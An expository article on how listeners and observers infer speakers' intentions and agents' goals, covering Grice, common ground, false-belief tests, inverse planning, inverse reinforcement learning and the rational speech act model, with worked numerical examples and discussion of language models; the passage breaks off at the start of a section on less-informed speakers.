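# Inferring what people intend from their words and actions, and whether language models can do it

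## What is the difference between what words say and what a speaker means?

Pragmatics is the study of how people use language in context, especially how a hearer works out what a speaker means from the words the speaker says. The words and the meaning often differ. Speakers hint, understate, joke and phrase requests as questions, and listeners usually understand them without noticing any effort. Philosophers and linguists have tried to explain this since the 1950s, while psychologists have studied the ability to understand other minds, which it seems to depend on. More recently, the same questions have come up about language models, computer systems that learn to produce text by training on enormous quantities of it. People now give these systems instructions in ordinary language and expect sensible results even when the wording is loose.

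The British philosopher Paul Grice, in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), gave an example that shows how much a person's purpose can differ from what their words say. A teacher writes a testimonial for a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy. It says only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he came to tutorials regularly. Neither remark is false or unkind, but anyone on the hiring committee would conclude that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy, and that the teacher wanted them to conclude this. If the teacher had sent the same two sentences to a language school that needed a reliable receptionist, they would have been a decent recommendation.

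The conventional meaning of an expression is what it means in a language across its occasions of use. Speaker meaning is what a particular speaker means by an utterance on a particular occasion. The letters to the committee and the language school have the same conventional meaning but different speaker meanings. An implicature is something a speaker conveys without literally saying it, such as the verdict on the pupil's philosophy. The teacher's communicative intention is what he is trying to get his audience to believe, do or recognise by writing the letter. An implicature can also be an everyday request. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, somebody asks "Could you close the door?" and the hearer closes it instead of answering "Yes".

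Even what a speaker has literally said depends on more than the conventional meaning of the words. Grice gives the example "He is in the grip of a vice". Someone who knows English but nothing about the circumstances cannot tell who "he" is, what time the speaker has in mind, or whether "vice" means a bad habit or a clamp.

### Grice's analysis of meaning

In an earlier paper, *Meaning*, Grice (1957) asked what it is to mean something. Spots on the skin mean measles, and three rings of a bus's bell mean that the bus is full. If the patient does not have measles, the spots did not mean measles. But three rings still mean that the bus is full even if the conductor rang by mistake. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and set out to explain the second kind, which words and some gestures also have.

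One tempting explanation is that a sign means whatever people have learned to believe on meeting it. Grice's reply was that people who see a man putting on a tail coat tend to conclude that he is off to a dance, and putting on a tail coat does not mean, in the relevant sense, that one is going to a dance. The proposal also has nothing to offer about what one speaker means on one occasion, which may depart from the usual meaning of the words. Grice suspected that this was the more basic notion and that the general meaning of a sign rests on it, though he admitted that the point was controversial. His own account therefore starts from the individual speaker. A person means something by an utterance when he or she intends:

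1. to produce some effect in an audience, for instance a belief;
2. that the audience recognise this intention;
3. that the recognition help to produce the effect.

Each clause is needed to rule out a counterexample. Suppose a man leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. He intends to produce a belief, but he has not told the detective anything, and his plan depends on the detective not seeing the intention. So the audience must be able to recognise the intention, but even that is not enough. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead, and no doubt intends her to recognise that intention. But the head would convince her whatever she thought Herod intended. Grice concludes that Herod has openly let Salome know that John is dead, but has not told her.

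The last clause captures that difference, which Grice illustrated with two cases. A man shows a husband a photograph of the husband's wife being too familiar with someone else. The photograph would arouse suspicion even if the husband had found it by accident. If the man draws the same scene instead, the effect depends entirely on whether the husband thinks the man is trying to inform him of something or just doodling. The man means something by the drawing but not by the photograph. The analysis also covers requests and orders. A policeman who waves a car down means something by it in this sense, but one who stops it by standing in its way does not.

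For a speaker to mean something by an utterance, the audience's recognition of the speaker's intention must give them a reason to respond as intended, not merely cause them to. If somebody blushed automatically whenever he recognised a certain grunt as an attempt to make him blush, the grunt would still mean nothing. Only the speaker's primary intention counts towards what they mean. If I tell a man something hoping it will lead him to sell his house, that hope is not part of what I mean. So one can understand perfectly what a person means and still have little idea what they are trying to achieve.

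Grice argued that people judge the intentions behind words much as they judge the intentions behind other acts, and he did not suppose that they need a special faculty to do so. They presume that a speaker intends what the words normally convey, as they presume that an agent intends the normal consequences of an action. When in doubt, they look to the context and to any obvious purpose. For example, if a man shouts for a pump at a fire, the context shows that he does not want a bicycle pump. If a man has just put a cigarette in his mouth and reaches into his pocket, he is probably looking for a light, because that fits his obvious purpose.

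### Working out an implicature

The 1957 analysis describes what the speaker intends but doesn't explain how a hearer could discover it when the words mean something else. The 1975 paper gives part of the explanation. Grice observed that conversation is usually, to some degree, a joint effort, and that participants expect each other to contribute what its accepted purpose requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle and placed four groups of more specific maxims under it. He gave each group a parallel from practical life because he wanted to treat talk as one kind of rational action.

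| Maxim | Instruction to the speaker | Practical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more | You need four screws, and your helper hands you four, not two or six |
| Quality | Do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for | You need sugar for a cake, and your helper does not hand you salt |
| Relation | Be relevant | While you mix the ingredients, your helper does not hand you a good book |
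| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | Your helper makes plain what he is doing and gets on with it |

People often break these maxims, and the effect depends on how they do it. A liar breaks one quietly and misleads. Someone who says "My lips are sealed" openly declines to cooperate. A speaker may also be unable to follow one maxim without breaking another. For example, a man who is asked where a friend lives may answer "Somewhere in the South of France." He gives less information than the questioner needs because he lacks evidence for anything more exact, and so he implicates that he does not know the town. The reference letter is an example of what Grice called flouting, in which a speaker breaks a maxim so blatantly that he must expect the audience to notice. A member of the committee could reason as follows.

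1. The teacher has written that the candidate's English is excellent and his attendance regular.
2. For a job in philosophy this is far less than we need, and the teacher knows it. On the face of it he has broken the maxim of quantity.
3. He is not refusing to cooperate, or he would not have written at all. Nor is he short of information, since the man is his pupil.
4. He must therefore want to convey something that he is reluctant to put on paper. That makes sense only if he thinks the candidate is no good at philosophy.
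5. He knows that we can work this out, and he has done nothing to stop us.
6. So he intends us to think it, or is at least willing that we should.

Some implicatures involve no breach of a conversational maxim. For example, a driver tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply is relevant only if the passer-by thinks the garage may be open and have petrol to sell, so the driver takes that to be part of the message.

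Because an implicature depends on this kind of reasoning and not just on the words, the speaker can cancel it. If the teacher had added that the man was also the best philosopher he had ever taught, the letter would have been odd but not contradictory. For the same reason, a speaker can say something true while implicating something false, and the teacher could always protest that he wrote nothing against his pupil. Implicatures can also be vague. A man who is asked how a friend is doing in his new job at a bank might reply that the friend "hasn't been to prison yet". This could mean that the friend is dishonest or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice allowed that when several explanations would make sense of a remark, the implicature may be no more definite than the list of them.

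Grice's scheme has weak points. He wanted to show that following the maxims is rational for anyone who cares about the goals of conversation, but admitted he was not sure it could be done. He also found relevance very hard to define, although several of his examples, including the garage, depend on it. The anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson later based their whole theory on relevance. According to the review *Meaning as mentalization* (2024), they dropped the cooperative principle and every other maxim, and held that hearers look for the interpretation with the greatest effect for the least effort, even when working out what a speaker literally said. Neither theory specifies how to weigh one candidate interpretation against another, and researchers have since developed formal models of the listener to try to fill that gap.

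### Common ground

The committee's reasoning would fail if the teacher did not know what job the candidate had applied for, or if the committee thought he did not know. Common ground is what people in a conversation take each other to know and accept, so they can all have the same information without it being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, and then separately emails Barney the same message. Both men know, but neither knows that the other does. If she writes to both in a single message, her visit becomes common ground between them.

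*Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) traces the idea to the openness in Grice's analysis, in which people who mean something expect both sides to recognise that they are trying to communicate. In the simplest case, Stalnaker identifies common ground with common belief. A proposition p is common belief in a group if everyone believes p, everyone believes that everyone believes p, and so on without end.

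Nobody could check such a series. The psychologist Herbert Clark (2025) calculates in *Common Ground* that, for a group of n people, the first four levels alone contain n + n² + n³ + n⁴ propositions about who believes what, which is 30 for two people, 120 for three and 340 for four. The philosopher David Lewis gave a more plausible account, which replaces the series with a shared basis. If two friends agree aloud to meet at the British Museum at noon, each knows that they made the agreement. The agreement itself indicates to each of them that the other knows of it and that they will meet, so neither has to think through any further levels.

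Common ground also changes as people talk. For example, Alice says she cannot come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob may not have known that Alice has a sister, but he can tell that she is taking this for granted, and he will normally accept it and carry on.

Common ground can be personal, coming from experiences that particular people have had together, or communal, coming from membership in the same group, such as dentists or San Franciscans. Clark thinks chatbots have little of either, because they have no life history to share and belong to no community beyond the speakers of a language. He says a nuclear physicist will therefore wonder whether to talk to one as they would to a colleague. His point about communities seems overstated, because the physicist can ask a technical question and judge from the answer, and Clark himself describes strangers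 finding out what they share in this way.

### Theory of mind

In Grice's account, hearers attribute intentions to speakers, and people who rely on common ground attribute beliefs to each other. Both use theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others in order to explain and predict what they do. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe these states directly and because assuming they exist helps predict behavior.

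Premack and Woodruff showed a chimpanzee named Sarah short videotapes of a man in a cage struggling to reach some bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. Sarah picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all three of her errors fell on one problem, in which the man had to unload heavy cement blocks from a box. Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that Sarah understood that the man wanted the bananas and that he knew how to get them. They conceded that this experiment could not rule out the possibility that she was completing a familiar sequence of events, or choosing what she would have done in the man's place.

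A better test uses a character with a false belief, because if a child and a character believe the same thing, the child can predict the character's behaviour from the facts alone. Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about beliefs*, told children stories in which a character puts an object in one place and leaves, and someone then moves it. The children had to point to where the character would look on returning. None of the three-year-olds pointed to the original place in both of the stories they heard, compared with 57% of children aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. In the best-known version of this false-belief task, by Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, a doll called Sally leaves a marble in her basket and another doll, Anne, moves it to a box. Besides asking where Sally would look, the experimenters asked where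 the marble really was and where it had been at the start, to check that wrong answers did not come from confusion or forgetting. Of 27 typically developing preschoolers, 23 passed.

Passing the test may not show that a child understands belief. In work reported by Medical Xpress (2021), the psychologist William Fabricius added a third box that stayed empty throughout. Asked where the character would look, young children chose the original box half the time and the irrelevant empty one the other half. They seem to have understood that someone who missed the move will look in the wrong place, but not what that person believes. With only two boxes, a child who reasons this way always answers correctly. The earlier study fits this explanation less well. On their second trial, Baron-Cohen and his colleagues hid the marble in the experimenter's pocket, which left two empty places to choose from,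 and the same 23 children passed again. Still, a correct answer is evidence of theory of mind only if the test rules out simpler ways of reaching it.

On Grice's analysis, a speaker intends the hearer to recognise that the speaker intends the hearer to believe something. This looks too complex for a three-year-old who fails the false-belief task, yet three-year-olds talk. *Meaning as mentalization* summarises the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello's view that a rudimentary grasp of minds is enough for early communication, given a readiness to share goals and attention with others. Grice himself denied that speakers usually work through an explicit plan. His analysis is probably best read as an account of what it is to mean something, not as a list of thoughts the speaker has.

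### The intentional stance

In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defines the intentional stance as a strategy of attributing beliefs and desires to a system and predicting that it will act rationally on them. This definition sets aside the question of what is inside a mind, so anything we can predict this way counts as an intentional system, whatever it is made of.

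For example, an opponent could in principle predict a chess program's next move from the physics of its circuits or from how its programmers designed it. Neither method is practical with a strong program, so it is more sensible to assume that the program wants to win, knows the rules and can see the board, and then to look for its best move. This works whether or not the program "really" has beliefs, a question that Dennett deliberately leaves open in a passage quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011). Grice's analysis is more demanding, because it concerns intentions that the speaker actually has. It may therefore be useful to treat a chatbot as though it wanted to answer a question, but it does not follow that the chatbot means anything by its answer in Grice's sense.

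### How developers train a language model

In the first stage of training a language model, called pretraining, developers split a large body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average of −log p(next token | all the tokens before it), which is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it may continue a question with more questions. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on human feedback, in which people compare the model's outputs and training favours the kind they prefer. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe chatbots as models of internet text that developers have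 refined in this way. Many models also practise on tasks with checkable results, such as programming, and many learn from images as well as text; the textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, uses "LLM", short for large language model, for both kinds. "Text-only" thus describes the first stage. An argument that nobody could learn what speakers mean from text alone is therefore about pretraining, and applying it to the chatbots people use requires a further step.

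## How can an observer infer someone's goal from what they do?

When Grice's man has a cigarette in his mouth and reaches into his pocket, an observer will conclude that he wants a light. Inverse planning is a mathematical account of how an observer could infer this, by asking which goals or beliefs would make the person's actions sensible. Psychologists use it as a theory of how people understand each other, and engineers use closely related methods to build machines that learn what people want by watching them.

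### Running a planner backwards

An inverse-planning model starts with a list of goals the person might have and a probability for each before the person acts.

1. A planner calculates how likely each action is under each goal. It gives every action a value, which is the reward the person can expect from taking it and then carrying on sensibly, less the effort. The probability of an action is exp(β × its value), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the available actions.
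2. Bayes' rule turns this around. The probability of a goal, given the actions, is proportional to the probability of the actions under that goal times the probability the goal had at the start.

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0, every action is equally likely whatever the goal, and as β grows, the best action becomes almost certain.

Suppose a person stands in a corridor with a café at the left end and a library at the right, and the observer thinks the person is equally likely to be going to either. A step towards the person's goal is worth 2 more than a step away from it. With β = 1, someone who wants the café steps left with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88, and someone who wants the library steps left with probability 0.12. Each step left therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the café by e², about 7.4.

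| | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a step left if the person wants the café | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Chance of a step left if the person wants the library | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Probability of the café before any step | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the café after one step left | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Probability of the café after two steps left | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The same two steps are stronger evidence of a person's goal if that person seldom errs than if they wander. Here β changes only how confident the observer is, but it can also change which goal seems most likely. If the observer starts by giving the café a probability of only 0.20, perhaps because this person usually goes to the library, two steps left raise it to 0.93 with β = 1 and to 0.40 with β = 0.25. Assuming perfect rationality is also risky, because a perfect planner never steps the wrong way, so a single stray step would permanently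 rule out the person's real goal.

### Testing the model against people's judgements

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people reason like this. They presented the model as a precise version of ideas such as Dennett's intentional stance. In the first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three goals marked A, B and C. The experimenters told them the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. The animation paused at various points, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

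Some mazes had a solid wall in the middle, and others had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went around a solid wall, people thought goals A and B were about equally likely, because the detour was the shortest way to either. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, they thought B was much less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. A planner gives the same result, because the detour is improbable under goal B only when the wall has a gap.

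Baker and his colleagues compared three inverse-planning models, which differed in the goals they allowed, with a simple rule that the goal is whatever the alien last moved towards. In a second experiment, participants saw a longer stretch of the route and judged what the alien had been aiming for earlier. In a third, 23 participants saw one or more complete routes and judged which of two paths the same alien would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings.

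| What the model allows | Judging during the journey | Judging in retrospect | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Simple rule: the last move shows the goal | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because a dot whose goal is A is usually moving towards A. Their predictions differed when the latest moves fitted A and B equally but the route as a whole favoured A. People then rated A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas the rule predicted about equal ratings. The third experiment is stronger evidence. If an alien kept passing through the same out-of-the-way square, people expected it to do so again from a new starting point, and only the model that included stops along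 the way predicted this well.

No single model matched people's ratings best in all three experiments, which might suggest that the researchers could always find some version to fit. They replied that in each experiment the model that best matched the ratings also best explained the aliens' movements, so an ideal observer would have chosen the same model. But the experimenters had told participants that the dots were agents with goals, and in the first two experiments they had marked the goals on the screen. The results show that people weigh evidence about goals well when they are given most of the possibilities.

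### Inferring beliefs and desires together

The 2009 models assumed that the agent knew the whole maze, so they could not represent a false belief like Sally's. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) proposed an extension that infers beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested a fuller version.

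In their main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. He can see a Korean food truck nearby, but a building hides the other parking space. He walks past the Korean truck, looks around the building, sees a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he likes Mexican food best and expected to find the Mexican truck, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. Both conclusions are needed to explain his walk. He would have stopped at the Korean truck if he preferred Korean food, or if he had already known what was behind the building.

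The model multiplies four probabilities for each combination of beliefs and desires:

- how likely those desires, initial beliefs and surroundings were to begin with;
- how likely the student was to see what he saw, given where the trucks were and what blocked his view;
- how likely he was to revise his beliefs in the way supposed, given what he saw;
- how likely he was to act as he did, given the revised beliefs and his desires, using the same formula with β.

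Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenes of this type. The model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with their ratings of desires and 0.78 with their ratings of beliefs. For a version in which the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. For a version in which walking took no effort, they were 0.75 for desires and 0.10 for beliefs. A rule that used only the direction of movement reached 0.62 for desires but 0.77 for beliefs, nearly matching the full model on beliefs.

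The 0.91 reflects fewer independent successes than it might seem, because the 73 scenes fell into seven types and people's ratings of desires hardly varied within a type. Baker and colleagues also left out five scenes that did not fit a rational agent, which is where a model of rational agents might fail. Their other experiment is more convincing. Participants could not see where three food carts were and had to infer the locations from the path of someone who could see them. The full model correlated at 0.91 with their answers, and the movement rule at only 0.61. People seem to have reasoned about what the person had seen and wanted, even though the question was only about the carts.

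In these studies the experimenters decided in advance what the agent could do and how much effort each action took. In ordinary life the observer has to think of the alternatives. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a language model read a short story, listed other things the people could have done, and scored each option for effort, for how well it met their goal, and for how much it exposed them to each other. An inverse-planning model then did the inference.

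For example, an observer who sees Alice and Bob take bites from the same burrito can infer that they are close, because sharing it would be uncomfortable for two people who had just met. The observer should infer much less if the food truck had only one burrito left, since Alice and Bob could not have bought one each. Chen and colleagues model such inferences by including an action's social discomfort as well as its physical demands. The discomfort is the action's interpersonal risk times (1 − intimacy)^γ, where γ controls how quickly closeness reduces discomfort. In six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants, the model captured people's inferences about desires, surroundings and relationships. It does not explain how people come up with the relevant alternatives, because it uses a language model to generate them.

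### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists developed a similar method for a different purpose. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to get as much reward as possible from a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action. Programmers often write this function themselves, but for a task such as driving it is easier to demonstrate good behaviour than to specify everything that makes it good. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

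They assumed that the behaviour was optimal and looked for a reward function under which it beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead calculates a probability for each possible reward function, which is essentially inverse planning with reward functions in place of a short list of goals. Another common version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people choose actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value, as in the corridor. Jara-Ettinger's *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* reviews the idea that theory of mind as a whole works this way. On this view, an observer has a model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and runs it forwards from supposed beliefs and desires to predict what someone will do, or backwards from their actions to infer what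 they believe and want.

Psychologists judge a model by how well it matches what observers conclude, including their mistakes, while engineers judge it by how well it recovers what the person really wants. A correlation of 0.97 with observers' ratings does not show that the observers were right. In the maze experiments, they could not be right or wrong, because the researchers had drawn the aliens' paths themselves and the aliens had no actual goals.

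### Why behaviour alone cannot settle what someone wants

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than any other. Doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best, so that ambiguity is harmless. More observation can resolve some other ambiguities. Someone who walks left down the corridor may want to reach the café or may only want to avoid the library. An observer can find out which by later watching them in a building with a café and no library.

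Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward function, and they offer a solution for agents whose choices are partly random. The corridor shows why randomness helps. A perfect planner who prefers the café steps left every time, however strong the preference is. A less reliable person steps left 88% of the time, and the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.88 / 0.12), is about 2. This equals β times the difference in value between the two steps, so an observer who knows β can calculate the difference.

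An observer who does not know β learns only the product, and several kinds of people would produce it:

- someone with β = 1, for whom a step left is worth 2 more than a step right;
- someone with β = 0.25, for whom it is worth 8 more;
- someone with β = −1, for whom it is worth 2 less.

The last person wants to go to the library but tends to walk away from it. All of them step left 88% of the time, so an observer could not tell them apart by watching for longer.

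Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this result. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains all the person's rationality and biases. Every planner p has an opposite, −p, which responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative. So −p with the reward function −R produces exactly the same behaviour as p with R. This is true in every environment, so varying the situation, which helped with the café and the library, does not distinguish the two pairs.

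Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the perverse one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing two signs adds very little to a program, so the two explanations are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, or that they are perfectly rational and value doing exactly what they do. A sensible explanation would have to specify human biases in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect it to need a longer program than the absurd ones, though they argue for this and do not prove it.

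Asking the person would not avoid the problem, because an answer is another piece of behaviour, and a perverse person might give perverse answers. Yet people constantly judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which do not come from observation. One is presumably that people usually try to get what they want. The theorem shows that concluding that Grice's man wants a light requires an assumption about people, though it gives no reason to doubt the conclusion. The designers of a machine would have to supply that assumption.

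### Which assumptions are good enough?

An observer who assumes that β is positive can rule out the perverse explanation and does not need to know β exactly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, if choices follow the formula with β, a method that uses the wrong value still recovers the right order of preference. For example, the people with β = 1 and β = 0.25 in the list above both prefer the café. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that methods that assume perfect rationality do not tolerate any error in that assumption, while those that assume noisy rationality tolerate many kinds of error.

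Real mistakes, however, often follow a pattern. Suppose someone wants the café, wrongly believes that it is at the right end of the corridor, and takes five steps to the right. The formula treats these as five separate slips. With β = 1, the odds favouring the library become e¹⁰, about 22,000 to 1, and the observer is almost certain of the wrong answer. A model that infers beliefs as well as desires can avoid this error if the false belief is among the possibilities it considers.

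Other patterns need their own models. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers people's preferences along with biases such as short-sighted planning. Zhi-Xuan's *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (2025) presents a system built on the assumption that people plan a little at a time. If somebody walks into a dead end, the system can infer that they didn't look far enough ahead, rather than that they wanted to be there. It handles hundreds of possible goals faster than real time, and a later version also uses spoken or written instructions.

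The more kinds of mistake a model allows, the more goals fit the same behaviour. If it allowed every possible mistake, behaviour would rule out no goals at all, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes. Researchers therefore have to decide which mistakes people are likely to make, using evidence from outside the behaviour they are trying to interpret, such as experiments in which they already know what the participants want.

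### Simulating the other person

Since the 1980s, philosophers and psychologists have disagreed about how people understand each other. According to the "theory theory", people use implicit general knowledge about how beliefs and desires lead to action. According to simulation theory, they use their own minds as a model, imagining themselves in the other person's position and seeing what they would decide to do.

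Inverse planning is compatible with both accounts, as Baker and colleagues acknowledged in 2009. The planner could be a theory of how people act, or it could be the observer's own ability to plan, applied to somebody else's goals. Baker and colleagues proposed to test this by measuring how participants themselves plan in a situation and checking whether this predicts how they interpret others in it. If people simulate, quirks in their own planning should show up in their judgements.

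An observer who simulates another person needs no separate theory of minds, but will attribute their own preferences to that person if they forget to set them aside. *Mind or Message?* (2026) changed only a model's own payoffs while keeping the transcript it read the same, and found that language models can make a similar mistake. These errors do not prove that the observer is simulating, since an observer with a theory of minds might also use their own preferences as a first guess about a stranger's.

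### Predicting from habits and scripts

A more radical alternative is to use scripts, which describe how people normally behave in a given situation, instead of inferring goals and beliefs. A driver who sees someone step onto a crossing only needs to know how people normally behave at crossings, not where this person is going or what they think. Computer scientists were already using scripts to interpret behaviour in the 1970s, but they had to write them by hand or estimate them from a lot of data.

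In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe ROTE, a system that observes a short stretch of behaviour and has a language model write many small Python programs that might have produced it, such as one that patrols a room clockwise. Each program predicts one action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε among the other actions. It then uses Bayes' rule to give programs that have predicted well so far more weight in the next prediction. The method resembles inverse planning, except that the hypotheses are routines instead of goals, and it doesn't need a planner to work out what a rational agent would do.

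Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where agents walk around and move coloured blocks. Ten people each acted out ten routines, and 25 others watched the first 20 steps of a recording and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted people's actions about as accurately as the human observers did, and more accurately than an inverse-planning system, a network trained to imitate behaviour, and a language model that simply guessed the next action. Its programs also beat the other methods when the agent moved to a new map, so it had learned more than a list of moves. Once ROTE has written the programs, running them takes much less computation than planning afresh at every step.

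The test favoured scripts, however, because the experimenters had asked the participants to follow them. Even so, human observers predicted some routines much better than ROTE did, including one with an obvious goal, moving all the pink blocks to a corner. In a simulated household, ROTE also beat the other systems at predicting the next action of agents doing chores, but it did significantly worse when Jha and colleagues restricted its programs to a rigid sequence of states. They suggest that traditional inverse planning may suit such settings better. Not all behaviour is routine, so an observer could reasonably use a script until the other person departs from it.

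Scripts are weakest at predicting what someone would do if they believed something different. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 destinations, some of which they may wrongly believe to be closed. A predictor that counts past visits will keep predicting that a pedestrian will go to a favourite café, and cannot predict what the pedestrian would do if they thought it was closed. Doering and colleagues trained a network with separate components for beliefs and desires, so that they could change a belief and see the effect on the prediction. Marking a place as closed made the network less likely to predict a visit there, though "in a complex way". They could train it this way only because they had created the pedestrians and knew what each one believed, which nobody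 knows about real people.

Jha and colleagues reply that if a belief is just a disposition to act in certain ways, a program that captures the disposition has captured the belief. In the false-belief task, a script that has Sally look wherever she left her marble correctly predicts that she will go to the basket, without representing any belief. But if Anne phones Sally to say that she has moved the marble, the script needs another line, and it needs another if Sally finds a note or sees the marble through a window. An observer who attributes beliefs to Sally can handle all these cases by asking where she now thinks the marble is.

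## How does a listener get from the words to the speaker's intention?

Choosing what to say is an action like any other, so a listener can interpret it by inverse planning. In an example from *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021), a dinner guest says "Pass the fish" when there are two fish dishes on the table. The words fit both dishes, but the host passes the one further from the guest, because the guest wouldn't need help with the dish right in front of them.

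### The rational speech act model

The rational speech act model turns this kind of reasoning into formulas. In the model, a listener reasons about a speaker, who in turn reasons about a simpler listener. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) tested an early version, and *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) set out the general form. In the formulas below, u is an utterance, m is something the speaker might mean by it, P(m) is how likely m is before anyone speaks, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

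1. The literal listener knows only the conventional meanings of words. L₀(m | u) ∝ P(m) if u is true of m, and is 0 otherwise.
2. The speaker favours utterances that would lead the literal listener to the right meaning without costing her much effort. S(u | m) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(m | u) − C(u)]), where C(u) is the cost of the utterance, for example its length.
3. The pragmatic listener works backwards from the utterance to the meaning. L₁(m | u) ∝ S(u | m) × P(m).

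The speaker's formula is the same one inverse planning uses for actions, with α in place of β, and the pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule just as an observer of actions does. But the speaker's goal is to change what somebody believes, so she needs some idea of how that person will react. In the model, she predicts the reaction of a literal listener, who interprets words only by their conventional meaning. Because the literal listener doesn't reason about the speaker, the regress of listeners thinking about speakers thinking about listeners stops there.

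The model is simpler than Grice's analysis, in which speakers intend their audience to recognise what they are trying to do. Its speaker plans for a literal listener who never thinks about intentions.

### Working through an example

Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on a table. The speaker has one of them in mind and can say one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The words are equally easy to say, she is equally likely to mean any of the objects, and α = 1. She says "blue".

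The literal listener, hearing "blue", gives each of the two blue objects a 50% chance of being the one the speaker means. The pragmatic listener works out how likely the speaker would be to say "blue" for each object. With these settings, the chance that the speaker uses a word that fits her object is proportional to 1 divided by the number of objects the word fits.

| What she means | Words that fit (number of objects each one fits) | Chance that she says "blue" |
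|---|---|---|
| Blue square | "blue" (2), "square" (2) | ½ ÷ (½ + ½) = 0.50 |
| Blue circle | "blue" (2), "circle" (1) | ½ ÷ (½ + 1) = 0.33 |
| Green square | "green" (1), "square" (2) | 0 |

The probability that she means the blue square is therefore 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.33), or 0.60. The pragmatic listener favours the blue square because a speaker who meant the circle would more often have said "circle".

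For other values of α, the probability is (2^α + 1) / (2^α + 3). It is 0.50 when α = 0, 0.71 when α = 2 and 0.89 when α = 4, so the speaker's choice of word reveals more when she chooses more carefully. The probability also depends on the cost of each word. If "circle" cost 0.69 more than the other words, a speaker who meant the circle would say "blue" half the time, and the probability would return to 0.50. Goodman and Frank describe experiments in which some messages cost the speaker money or took longer to type, and listeners adjusted their interpretations accordingly.

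### Speakers who know less or care about something else

The listener in the example assumes that the speaker knows which object she means and wants only to identify it. In other versions of the model, the listener also has to infer what the speaker knows or what she is trying to convey.

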